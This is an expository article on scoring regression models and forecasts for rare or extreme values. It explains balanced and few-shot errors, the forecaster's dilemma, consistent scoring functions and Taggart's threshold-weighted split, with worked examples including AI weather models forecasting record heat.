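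The objection is weaker where the threshold has a meaning outside the dataset. For example, a city that must warn residents when levels exceed 150 micrograms has a reason to separate hours above that level from hours below it. But precision still depends on the target distribution, just as it depends on prevalence in classification.

### Many-, medium- and few-shot scores

Research on neural networks mostly uses a different method. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2021) divides the target range into narrow bins and groups them by number of training cases. Bins with more than 100 cases are *many-shot*, those with 20 to 100 are *medium-shot* and those with fewer than 20 are *few-shot*. The paper reports the error for each of the three groups and for the whole test set.

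One of their tasks is to estimate people's ages from photographs, with a bin for each year of age. The fullest bin has 7,149 training images and the emptiest has one. They compared ordinary training with a version that gives more weight to rare ages and smooths the network's internal representation across neighbouring ages. They also tested both models on two test sets, one that they had balanced across ages and one with the same skewed distribution as the training data. The table gives the MAE in years:

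| Test set | Training | All | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | Ordinary | 8.06 | 7.23 | 15.12 | 26.33 |
| Balanced | Modified | **7.78** | **7.20** | **12.61** | **22.19** |
| Skewed | Ordinary | **5.84** | **5.72** | 15.11 | 30.54 |
| Skewed | Modified | 5.90 | 5.77 | **9.94** | **25.17** |

On the skewed test set, the modified model has a slightly higher overall error, even though its few-shot error is more than five years lower. That improvement barely affects the overall figure because, judging by the scores, about 99% of the images come from many-shot ages. Yang and colleagues conclude that a skewed test set gives a biased evaluation. But for an application whose users have the same age distribution as the training data, 5.84 and 5.90 are the right figures to compare, and they are nearly equal.

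The balanced test set is not fully balanced. Many-shot ages must supply at least 89% of its images for those three regional errors to average 8.06. Most ages probably have more than 100 training images, and the rarest ages have too few photographs to fill an equal share of a test set. This imbalance is why Ren and colleagues' balanced MAE for ordinary training on this task was so much higher.

### Objections to the three regions

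Puetz and colleagues first object that the cutoffs are arbitrary. The cutoffs come from classification, where each class is a natural unit, but the number of cases in a regression bin depends on the bin's width. An age with 25 training images is medium-shot, but merging five such ages would produce a many-shot bin. Collecting more data in the same proportions also moves bins from one region to another. Some regions can be empty. The battery-charge task has only many-shot bins, and the tyre-temperature task has no many-shot bins.

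Yang and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt raw counts. They trained similar networks on a classification task and on age estimation, with identical distributions of training cases. The correlation between a bin's error and its number of cases was −0.76 for classification but only −0.47 for age, because a network can learn about 41-year-olds from people aged 40 and 42. Smoothing the counts over neighbouring ages strengthened the age correlation to −0.83, but the three regions use the unsmoothed counts. On another task, rating how similar two sentences are, a model trained in the ordinary way had a lower MSE in the few-shot region (0.984) than in the medium-shot region (1.520).

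The second objection is that cases can be unevenly spread within a region. In the PM2.5 task, the few-shot region covers concentrations from about 300 to about 1,000, but most of its cases are near 300. Puetz and colleagues report a few-shot MAE of 159.8, which is lower than the balanced MAE of 185.3 for the whole range. The average within the region hides the largest errors, as an ordinary average does. This average can also change between test sets, which may be why the same ordinary model has a few-shot error of 26.33 in one half of the age table and 30.54 in the other. Small numbers of images could also explain the difference.

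Their third objection is that with three scores, there is no rule for weighing a gain in one region against a loss in another. Among their four artificial models, the one that is accurate only in the tails is the worst in the many-shot region and the best in the other two. Averaging the three scores would rank it above the model that is mediocre everywhere (2.13 against 2.88), but nothing justifies weighting the regions equally.

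### What a single score leaves out

Puetz and colleagues accept that separate scores are useful for diagnosis. Balanced MAE does supply a rule, but it doesn't show where the errors are. If ordinary and hot days get equal weight, model A, which is much less accurate on hot days, has the same balanced MAE as a model that is off by 3 °C every day. An electricity company would want model A and a fire service would want the other model, but neither could tell them apart from the balanced score.

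Separate scores also let readers apply their own weights. Someone who expects 10% hot days can calculate that model A would be off by 1.4 °C on average and the other model by 3 °C. If one model is better in every region, as the modified age model is on the balanced test set, readers can tell which is better without choosing weights.

These advantages don't depend on the cutoffs of 20 and 100. Wibbeke and colleagues suggest drawing the boundaries by practical importance where that differs from frequency. For particle pollution, the guideline values of 50 and 150 would give three regions with the same meaning in Beijing and Oslo, however many training cases each contains. Wide regions still mix easy and hard values, so an error curve over narrow bins, with the number of test cases in each, is more informative.

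## Why weighting by the true value can reward exaggerated predictions

Scores that emphasise rare target values can rank exaggerated predictions above the best possible ones. Because of shrinkage towards the mean, even an ideal predictor's outputs are too low on average in cases that turn out extremely high. A model that exaggerates has smaller errors in those cases, and a score that gives them extra weight may not count the larger errors the model makes elsewhere.

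### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with the simulation mentioned earlier, in which the inputs leave two thirds of the target's variance of 1 unexplained. They compare the ideal forecast with one that always predicts the mean, 0, and with a deliberately bad one that adds 2.5 to the ideal forecast every time:

| Forecast | MSE, all cases | MSE, largest 5% of outcomes | MAE, all cases | MAE, largest 5% of outcomes |
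| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | **0.67** | 2.12 | **0.64** | 1.35 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Ideal plus 2.5 | 6.96 | **1.61** | 2.51 | **1.16** |

Over all cases, the biased forecast has more than ten times the MSE of the ideal one, but it has the lower MSE on the largest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.06. The ideal forecast averages a third of that in the same cases, so it is about 1.38 too low on average. The biased forecast adds 2.5 to the ideal one, so it is about 1.12 too high on average.

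Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy, and careful forecasters look incompetent. One of their examples is the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later.

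The dilemma is worst when the target is hard to predict. If the inputs left less than about 61% of the variance unexplained, adding 2.5 would no longer beat the ideal forecast on the largest outcomes, but smaller exaggerations still would. With 20% of the variance unexplained, for example, adding any amount up to about 0.8 lowers the MSE on the top 5%.

Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. They compared a simple model with a flexible one whose coefficients and volatility could change over time. Both models gave probabilities for a range of outcomes, so the researchers scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the absolute error to such forecasts. For economic growth one quarter ahead, the flexible model scored better over all quarters, 0.292 against 0.330. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the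 lowest growth, the simple model scored slightly better, 0.654 against 0.659, and its lead was larger for forecasts four quarters ahead.

The restricted scores for inflation were even stranger because all four models in the study appeared to forecast high inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, even though the one-quarter-ahead forecasts could use more recent data. There were only about ten quarters of high inflation, so chance may have contributed.

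### Consistent scoring functions

Statisticians use the term *scoring function* for an error measure that compares one prediction with one outcome. Gneiting calls a scoring function $S$ *consistent* for the mean if predicting the mean always gives the lowest expected score, whatever the distribution of the outcome $Y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(\mathbb{E}[Y],\,Y)\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[S(a,\,Y)\big]\quad\text{for every prediction } a$$

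A score is *strictly* consistent for a property of the distribution, such as its mean, if predicting that property gives a lower expected score than any other prediction. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, and absolute error is consistent for the median. Under a consistent score, forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their honest estimate of that property.

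Squared error is one of many scoring functions that are consistent for the mean. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, they all have the form

$$S(\hat{y},y)=G(y)-G(\hat{y})-G'(\hat{y})\,(y-\hat{y})$$

where $G$ is a convex function, meaning that its slope never decreases, and $G'$ is its slope. Choosing $G(t)=t^2$ gives the squared error.

Multiplying a consistent score by a weight that depends on the outcome generally destroys this property. Suppose a case with inputs $x$ has an uncertain target value $Y$, and each squared error gets a weight $w(Y)$. The expected weighted error of a prediction $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[w(Y)(Y-a)^2\mid x]$. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is zero when

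$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(Y)(Y-a)\mid x\big]=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(Y)\,Y\mid x]}{\mathbb{E}[w(Y)\mid x]}$$

The best prediction is now a weighted mean, which is shifted towards the values with large weights. Gneiting proves more generally that the forecaster should act as if the probability of each outcome had been multiplied by its weight. Under a weighted absolute error, the best prediction is the median of this altered distribution.

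On the road with the undetected slope, the car accelerates at 0.8 or 1.2 m/s² with equal probability, and the ideal prediction is 1.0. If errors at 1.2 count three times as much, the prediction that minimizes the weighted MSE is $(0.8+3\times1.2)/4=1.1$. Without any new information about the road, a model that predicts 1.1 instead of 1.0 lowers its weighted MSE from 0.04 to 0.03, while its ordinary MSE rises from 0.04 to 0.05.

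Scoring only the extreme cases gives all other cases a weight of zero. The prediction with the best expected score is then the average outcome among extreme cases, however rare they are. Relevance functions can have the same effect. Suppose that after certain weather the nitrogen dioxide level is 40 micrograms in 99% of hours and 150 in the remaining 1%. Ribeiro and Moniz's function based on the European directive gives 40 a relevance of 0 and 150 a relevance of 1. The prediction with the lowest expected SERA is therefore 150, although the mean is 41.1.

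Weights can also favour predictions that are too low. Squared percentage error divides each squared error by the square of the outcome, which gives small outcomes more weight. If a shop will sell either 50 or 100 items with equal probability, the best prediction under this score is 60, which is below the mean of 75.

Weights that depend only on the inputs don't cause this problem. For given inputs, such a weight is a constant, so it cancels in the formula and the best prediction is still the mean. This is an advantage of Krell and Wehbe's input weights over their target weights.

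### Stretched predictions under a balanced error

Inverse-density weights depend on the true value, so they reward exaggeration too. In the Gaussian example, the target has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and $s$ is the share of the variance that the inputs leave unexplained. For a case whose ideal prediction is $m$, the target follows a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $s$. Dividing the density of this curve by the overall target density gives

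$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-m)^2}{2s}+\frac{y^2}{2}\right)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{1-s}{2s}\Big(y-\frac{m}{1-s}\Big)^2\right)$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". The result is another bell curve, centred on $m/(1-s)$. The best prediction under inverse-density weights is therefore the ideal prediction divided by $1-s$. Because the mean and median of a bell curve coincide, this holds for both squared and absolute errors.

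With $s=0.2$, every prediction is 1.25 times as far from the mean as it should be. This exactly cancels the shrinkage, so cases with a true value of 3 now get an average prediction of 3 instead of 2.4. But stretching the predictions also increases their random variation. Among cases with the same true value, the variance of the predictions rises from $s(1-s)=0.16$ to $s/(1-s)=0.25$:

| Mean squared error | Ideal predictions | Stretched predictions |
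| --- | --- | --- |
| At a true value of 0 | **0.16** | 0.25 |
| At 1 or −1 | **0.20** | 0.25 |
| At 2 or −2 | 0.32 | **0.25** |
| At 3 or −3 | 0.52 | **0.25** |
| All cases (ordinary MSE) | **0.20** | 0.25 |
| Equal weight from −3 to 3 | 0.28 | **0.25** |

The two averages rank the predictors in opposite orders. Stretching the predictions helps when the true value is more than 1.5 from the mean. Those values cover half of the range from −3 to 3 but only about 13% of cases.

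Full inverse weighting over an unbounded range is an idealisation, because the weights would grow without limit. A case four standard deviations from the mean would weigh almost 3,000 times as much as one at the mean. Real balanced scores cover a finite range, which reduces the incentive to exaggerate near its ends. When the ideal prediction is 2.4, the best prediction for a balanced error over −3 to 3 is about 2.6, compared with 3.0 over an unbounded range.

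The range also determines whether a given amount of stretching pays. Between −2.5 and 2.5, the ideal predictions would have a slightly lower balanced error than those stretched by 1.25, 0.243 against 0.25. A smaller stretch would still beat them. The next table gives the best single multiplier for the range from −3 to 3 and its effect on both averages:

| Unexplained share $s$ | Best multiplier | Ordinary MSE: ideal → stretched | Balanced squared error: ideal → stretched |
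| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.050 → 0.051 | 0.055 → 0.052 |
| 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.200 → 0.219 | 0.280 → 0.231 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.500 → 0.625 | 1.000 → 0.750 |

When half the variance is unpredictable, a developer could cut the balanced error by a quarter just by multiplying every prediction by 1.5. A lower balanced error therefore does not by itself show that a new method gets more information from the inputs.

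Choosing test cases by their true value has the same effect as weighting them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the probabilities of events in simulated worlds, illustrates this with a forecaster who knows only how the true probabilities are distributed. The forecaster's best answer is the average of those probabilities. If that average is 0.2, but the organisers pick questions so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the forecaster's average squared distance from the true probability is $1/12+0.3^2\approx0.17$. Always answering 0.5 gives about 0.08. The effect was small in the benchmark, where a forecast based on past frequencies scored 0.074, narrowly better than the 0.075 for a constant 0.5. Selecting questions by something the forecaster also knows, such as how far ahead the event lies, would not cause the problem.

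### When stretched predictions are right

Stretched predictions are ideal if the model will be used on a population with a flat target distribution and target shift holds, as Ren and colleagues assume. Extreme values would then be more common among cases with the same inputs, so the average outcome for those inputs would also be more extreme.

Their training loss is designed to produce this prediction. In their experiment on estimating ages from photographs, it reduced the error on the rarest ages from 26.3 to 23.1 years and raised it on common ages from 7.2 to 7.6 years. They also tested it on artificial data, choosing the target values first and deriving the inputs from them. They subtracted noise in the training data but not in the test data, so this is not quite target shift, because a given target value has varying inputs in training but only one in testing. When the training data were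 very uneven, an ordinary linear fit had an MSE of 5.5 on the evenly spread test set, and inverse-density weights reduced it to 1.4.

Few applications have a flat target distribution, though. Puetz and colleagues describe the aim of their field as good performance on a more balanced distribution than that of the training data. Their main reason is that rare values can be dangerous or medically important. A heart-rate monitor will encounter very high heart rates less often than normal ones, so weighting them equally reflects the importance of the high rates rather than how often they are expected to occur.

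Those weights can still be right if they are proportional to the harm that errors of the same size do at each heart rate. The stretched prediction then minimises the expected harm. In the Gaussian example, an error three standard deviations from the mean would have to do 90 times as much harm as the same error at the mean. Users would also have to know that the output no longer estimates the average outcome. When the predictor stretched by 1.25 outputs 2.5, the true values average 2.0.

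The conflict disappears as $s$ approaches zero, because there is no shrinkage left to cancel. It should hardly affect the battery-charge task of Puetz and colleagues, where similar inputs nearly always have similar charges. Much more of the target may be unpredictable in their air-quality tasks, so weighting by the true value could strongly reward exaggerated predictions there.

Conditional errors are still useful for diagnosis if people look at the whole range of true values. In the simulation, the biased forecast has a mean squared error of about 6.5 at a true value of 0, compared with 0.2 for the ideal forecast. Its balanced error over −3 to 3 is also higher, at 7.8 compared with 1.6, because adding 2.5 makes predictions for low outcomes much worse. However, balanced errors favour predictions that are exaggerated in both directions, which are harder to recognise. Lerch and colleagues recommend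 grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome, since an ideal forecast should match the average outcome in every such group.

Grouping by forecast works for checking a single model, but it can fail in a competition. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a hypothetical weather agency comparing how well two systems forecast heavy rain. If the agency scores only the hours when at least one system forecasts 20 mm or more, a system can sometimes gain by forecasting 20 mm just to get an hour included. If it scores only the hours when system A forecasts that much, the developers of A can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

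### Splitting the squared error into consistent parts

Taggart's solution is to keep every case and split the squared error into parts that emphasise different ranges. For a boundary $a$, the part that emphasises values above it is

$$S_{\text{above}}(\hat{y},y)=(y-a)_+^2-(\hat{y}-a)_+^2-2\,(y-\hat{y})\,(\hat{y}-a)_+$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The part for the range below is what remains of the squared error, $S_{\text{below}}=(\hat{y}-y)^2-S_{\text{above}}$.

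Suppose the forecast is 8, the outcome is 12 and the boundary is 10. The squared error is 16. In the formula, $(y-a)_+^2=2^2=4$, and the other two terms are zero because the forecast is below the boundary. The upper part is therefore 4, and the lower part is the remaining 12.

Both parts are consistent for the mean because each has Savage's form. For the upper part, $G$ is $(t-a)^2$ above the boundary and zero below it, and is still convex. An exaggerated forecast therefore cannot have a lower expected score on either part than a forecast of the true mean.

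The split can also be interpreted in terms of decisions. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves that every consistent score for the mean is a mixture of simple scores, each for one decision threshold. For example, suppose an investor pays $\theta$ for an asset if its forecast value is higher than $\theta$. If $\theta$ lies between the forecast and the outcome, the investor makes the wrong decision and loses $|y-\theta|$, either as an actual loss or as a missed profit. Otherwise the decision is right and the investor loses nothing. Adding up these losses over all thresholds and doubling the total gives the squared error.

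The upper part counts only thresholds above $a$. With a forecast of 8 and an outcome of 12, investors with thresholds between 10 and 12 miss profits of up to 2, and the doubled total is 4. Those with thresholds between 8 and 10 miss profits of 2 to 4, and their doubled total is 12, the rest of the squared error of 16. Taggart's weights therefore apply to decisions based on the forecast, whereas balanced errors and SERA weight the outcomes.

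To show what the split can reveal, Taggart simulated 10,000 cases with two forecast systems. System A's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.4 when the outcome is far below 10 and about 3.6 when it is far above. For system B the standard deviation is always 2:

| Average score | System A | System B | 95% interval for A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 | −0.12 to 0.36 |
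| Part below 10 | **0.61** | 2.65 | −2.16 to −1.92 |
| Part above 10 | 3.53 | **1.36** | 1.97 to 2.36 |

The overall MSE doesn't distinguish the systems, but its parts show clearly that A is better for low values and B for high ones. Taggart suggests using A when both forecasts are below 10, B when both are above, and perhaps their average when one is below and the other above. This example doesn't test the protection against exaggeration. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 15, so only about 2% of their variance is unpredictable, and averaging the errors on outcomes above 10 would also have favoured B.

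In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with a boundary of 1.64, the expected upper part is about 0.016 for the ideal forecast and 3.3 for the forecast that adds 2.5, so exaggerating no longer improves the score. But always predicting 0 also scores about 0.016, because the ideal forecast exceeds 1.64 in only 0.2% of cases and the upper part does not distinguish between forecasts below the boundary. Lerch and colleagues report nearly the same pattern for a threshold-weighted version of the CRPS, with scores of 0.018 for the ideal forecast, 0.019 for one that ignores the inputs and 0.575 for the exaggerated one.

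Threshold-weighted scores can also mislead in small test sets. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, any forecast below it gets a perfect score on the part above the threshold, and every forecast above it is a false alarm. In an experiment by Lerch and colleagues, extreme values were more common than a bell curve would predict. As they raised the threshold in test sets of 100 cases, statistical tests increasingly favoured a forecast that assumed a bell curve over a more accurate one. They concluded that weighted scores make results on extremes easier to interpret but do little to help identify the better forecast.

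### Record-breaking weather under two scores

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the split to the dispute over record-breaking weather. They compared HRES, the physics-based model, with three AI models on forecasts for 2022. When they scored only the cases in which a record occurred, HRES generally had the lowest error, in line with the earlier study, also led by Zhongwei Zhang, that found it better at predicting records. But on Taggart's score, with the previous record as the boundary, HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer forecast lengths.

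The results for heat records show why:

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Forecast records ÷ actual records | False alarms' share of the threshold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | **47%** | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | **29%** | 0.38 | 19% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |

HRES misses the fewest heat records but forecasts 52% more records than occur. Scoring forecasts only where records actually occur leaves out its false alarms, which make up most of its threshold score.

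Taggart's score is also biased in this comparison. With a boundary of 10, forecasting 8 when the outcome is 12 adds 4 to the upper part, but forecasting 12 when the outcome is 8 adds 12. Biegert and colleagues point out that the score therefore penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. This asymmetry arises because the score is consistent for the mean. It doesn't reflect the actual harm, since many weather services would consider the miss worse. The score also suits AI models that learned to predict the mean better than it suits HRES, which calculates one possible course of the weather. A realistic course should contain about as many records as the real weather does. By that standard, HRES does well on cold and wind records, with ratios of 0.95 and 0.99, but predicts too many heat records.

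Biegert and colleagues also measured the forecasts' informativeness separately from their systematic over- or underprediction. The models' forecasts were about equally informative about records, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so, and most of the difference in scores came from systematic errors. Biegert and colleagues leave open whether any score is suitable for judging single-valued forecasts of extremes.

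Forecasts that give probabilities avoid part of this difficulty, because users can decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters. The forecaster's dilemma can still affect these forecasts, and *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) avoids it by using the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare an AI model with a physics-based one on heavy rain. Users who need a single number can ask for a quantile instead of the mean. If forecasting too little rain is nine times as bad for them as forecasting too much, the suitable quantile is the value that rainfall has a 90% chance of staying below. Taggart's split also works for quantiles.

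### Consistent scores and comparisons between datasets

Removing the incentive to exaggerate does not make scores comparable between datasets, because the upper part is still an average over the test cases and so depends on how often high values occur. Suppose the outcome each day is either 8 or 12, and a model always forecasts 8. With a boundary of 10, its average upper part is 0.04 if the outcome is 12 on 1% of days and 0.80 if it is 12 on 20% of days.

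Dividing the score by the share of high days gives 4 in both datasets, but only because this model has no false alarms. If it also forecasts 12 on 1% of the low days, the divided score is 15.9 in the first dataset and 4.5 in the second. The first dataset has far more low days per high day, so it also has more false alarms per high day. A spam filter's precision falls for the same reason when spam is rare.

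Weighting cases to a common target distribution, the remedy for target shift, also changes the best prediction. These weights depend on the outcome, so the best prediction becomes the one that suits the common distribution. A model that is ideal for the first dataset can then score worse than one that exaggerates or understates. The same happens without weights if the model is used on a population with that target distribution, because the average outcome for given inputs is different there. Weighting by inputs, the remedy for covariate shift, leaves the best prediction unchanged.
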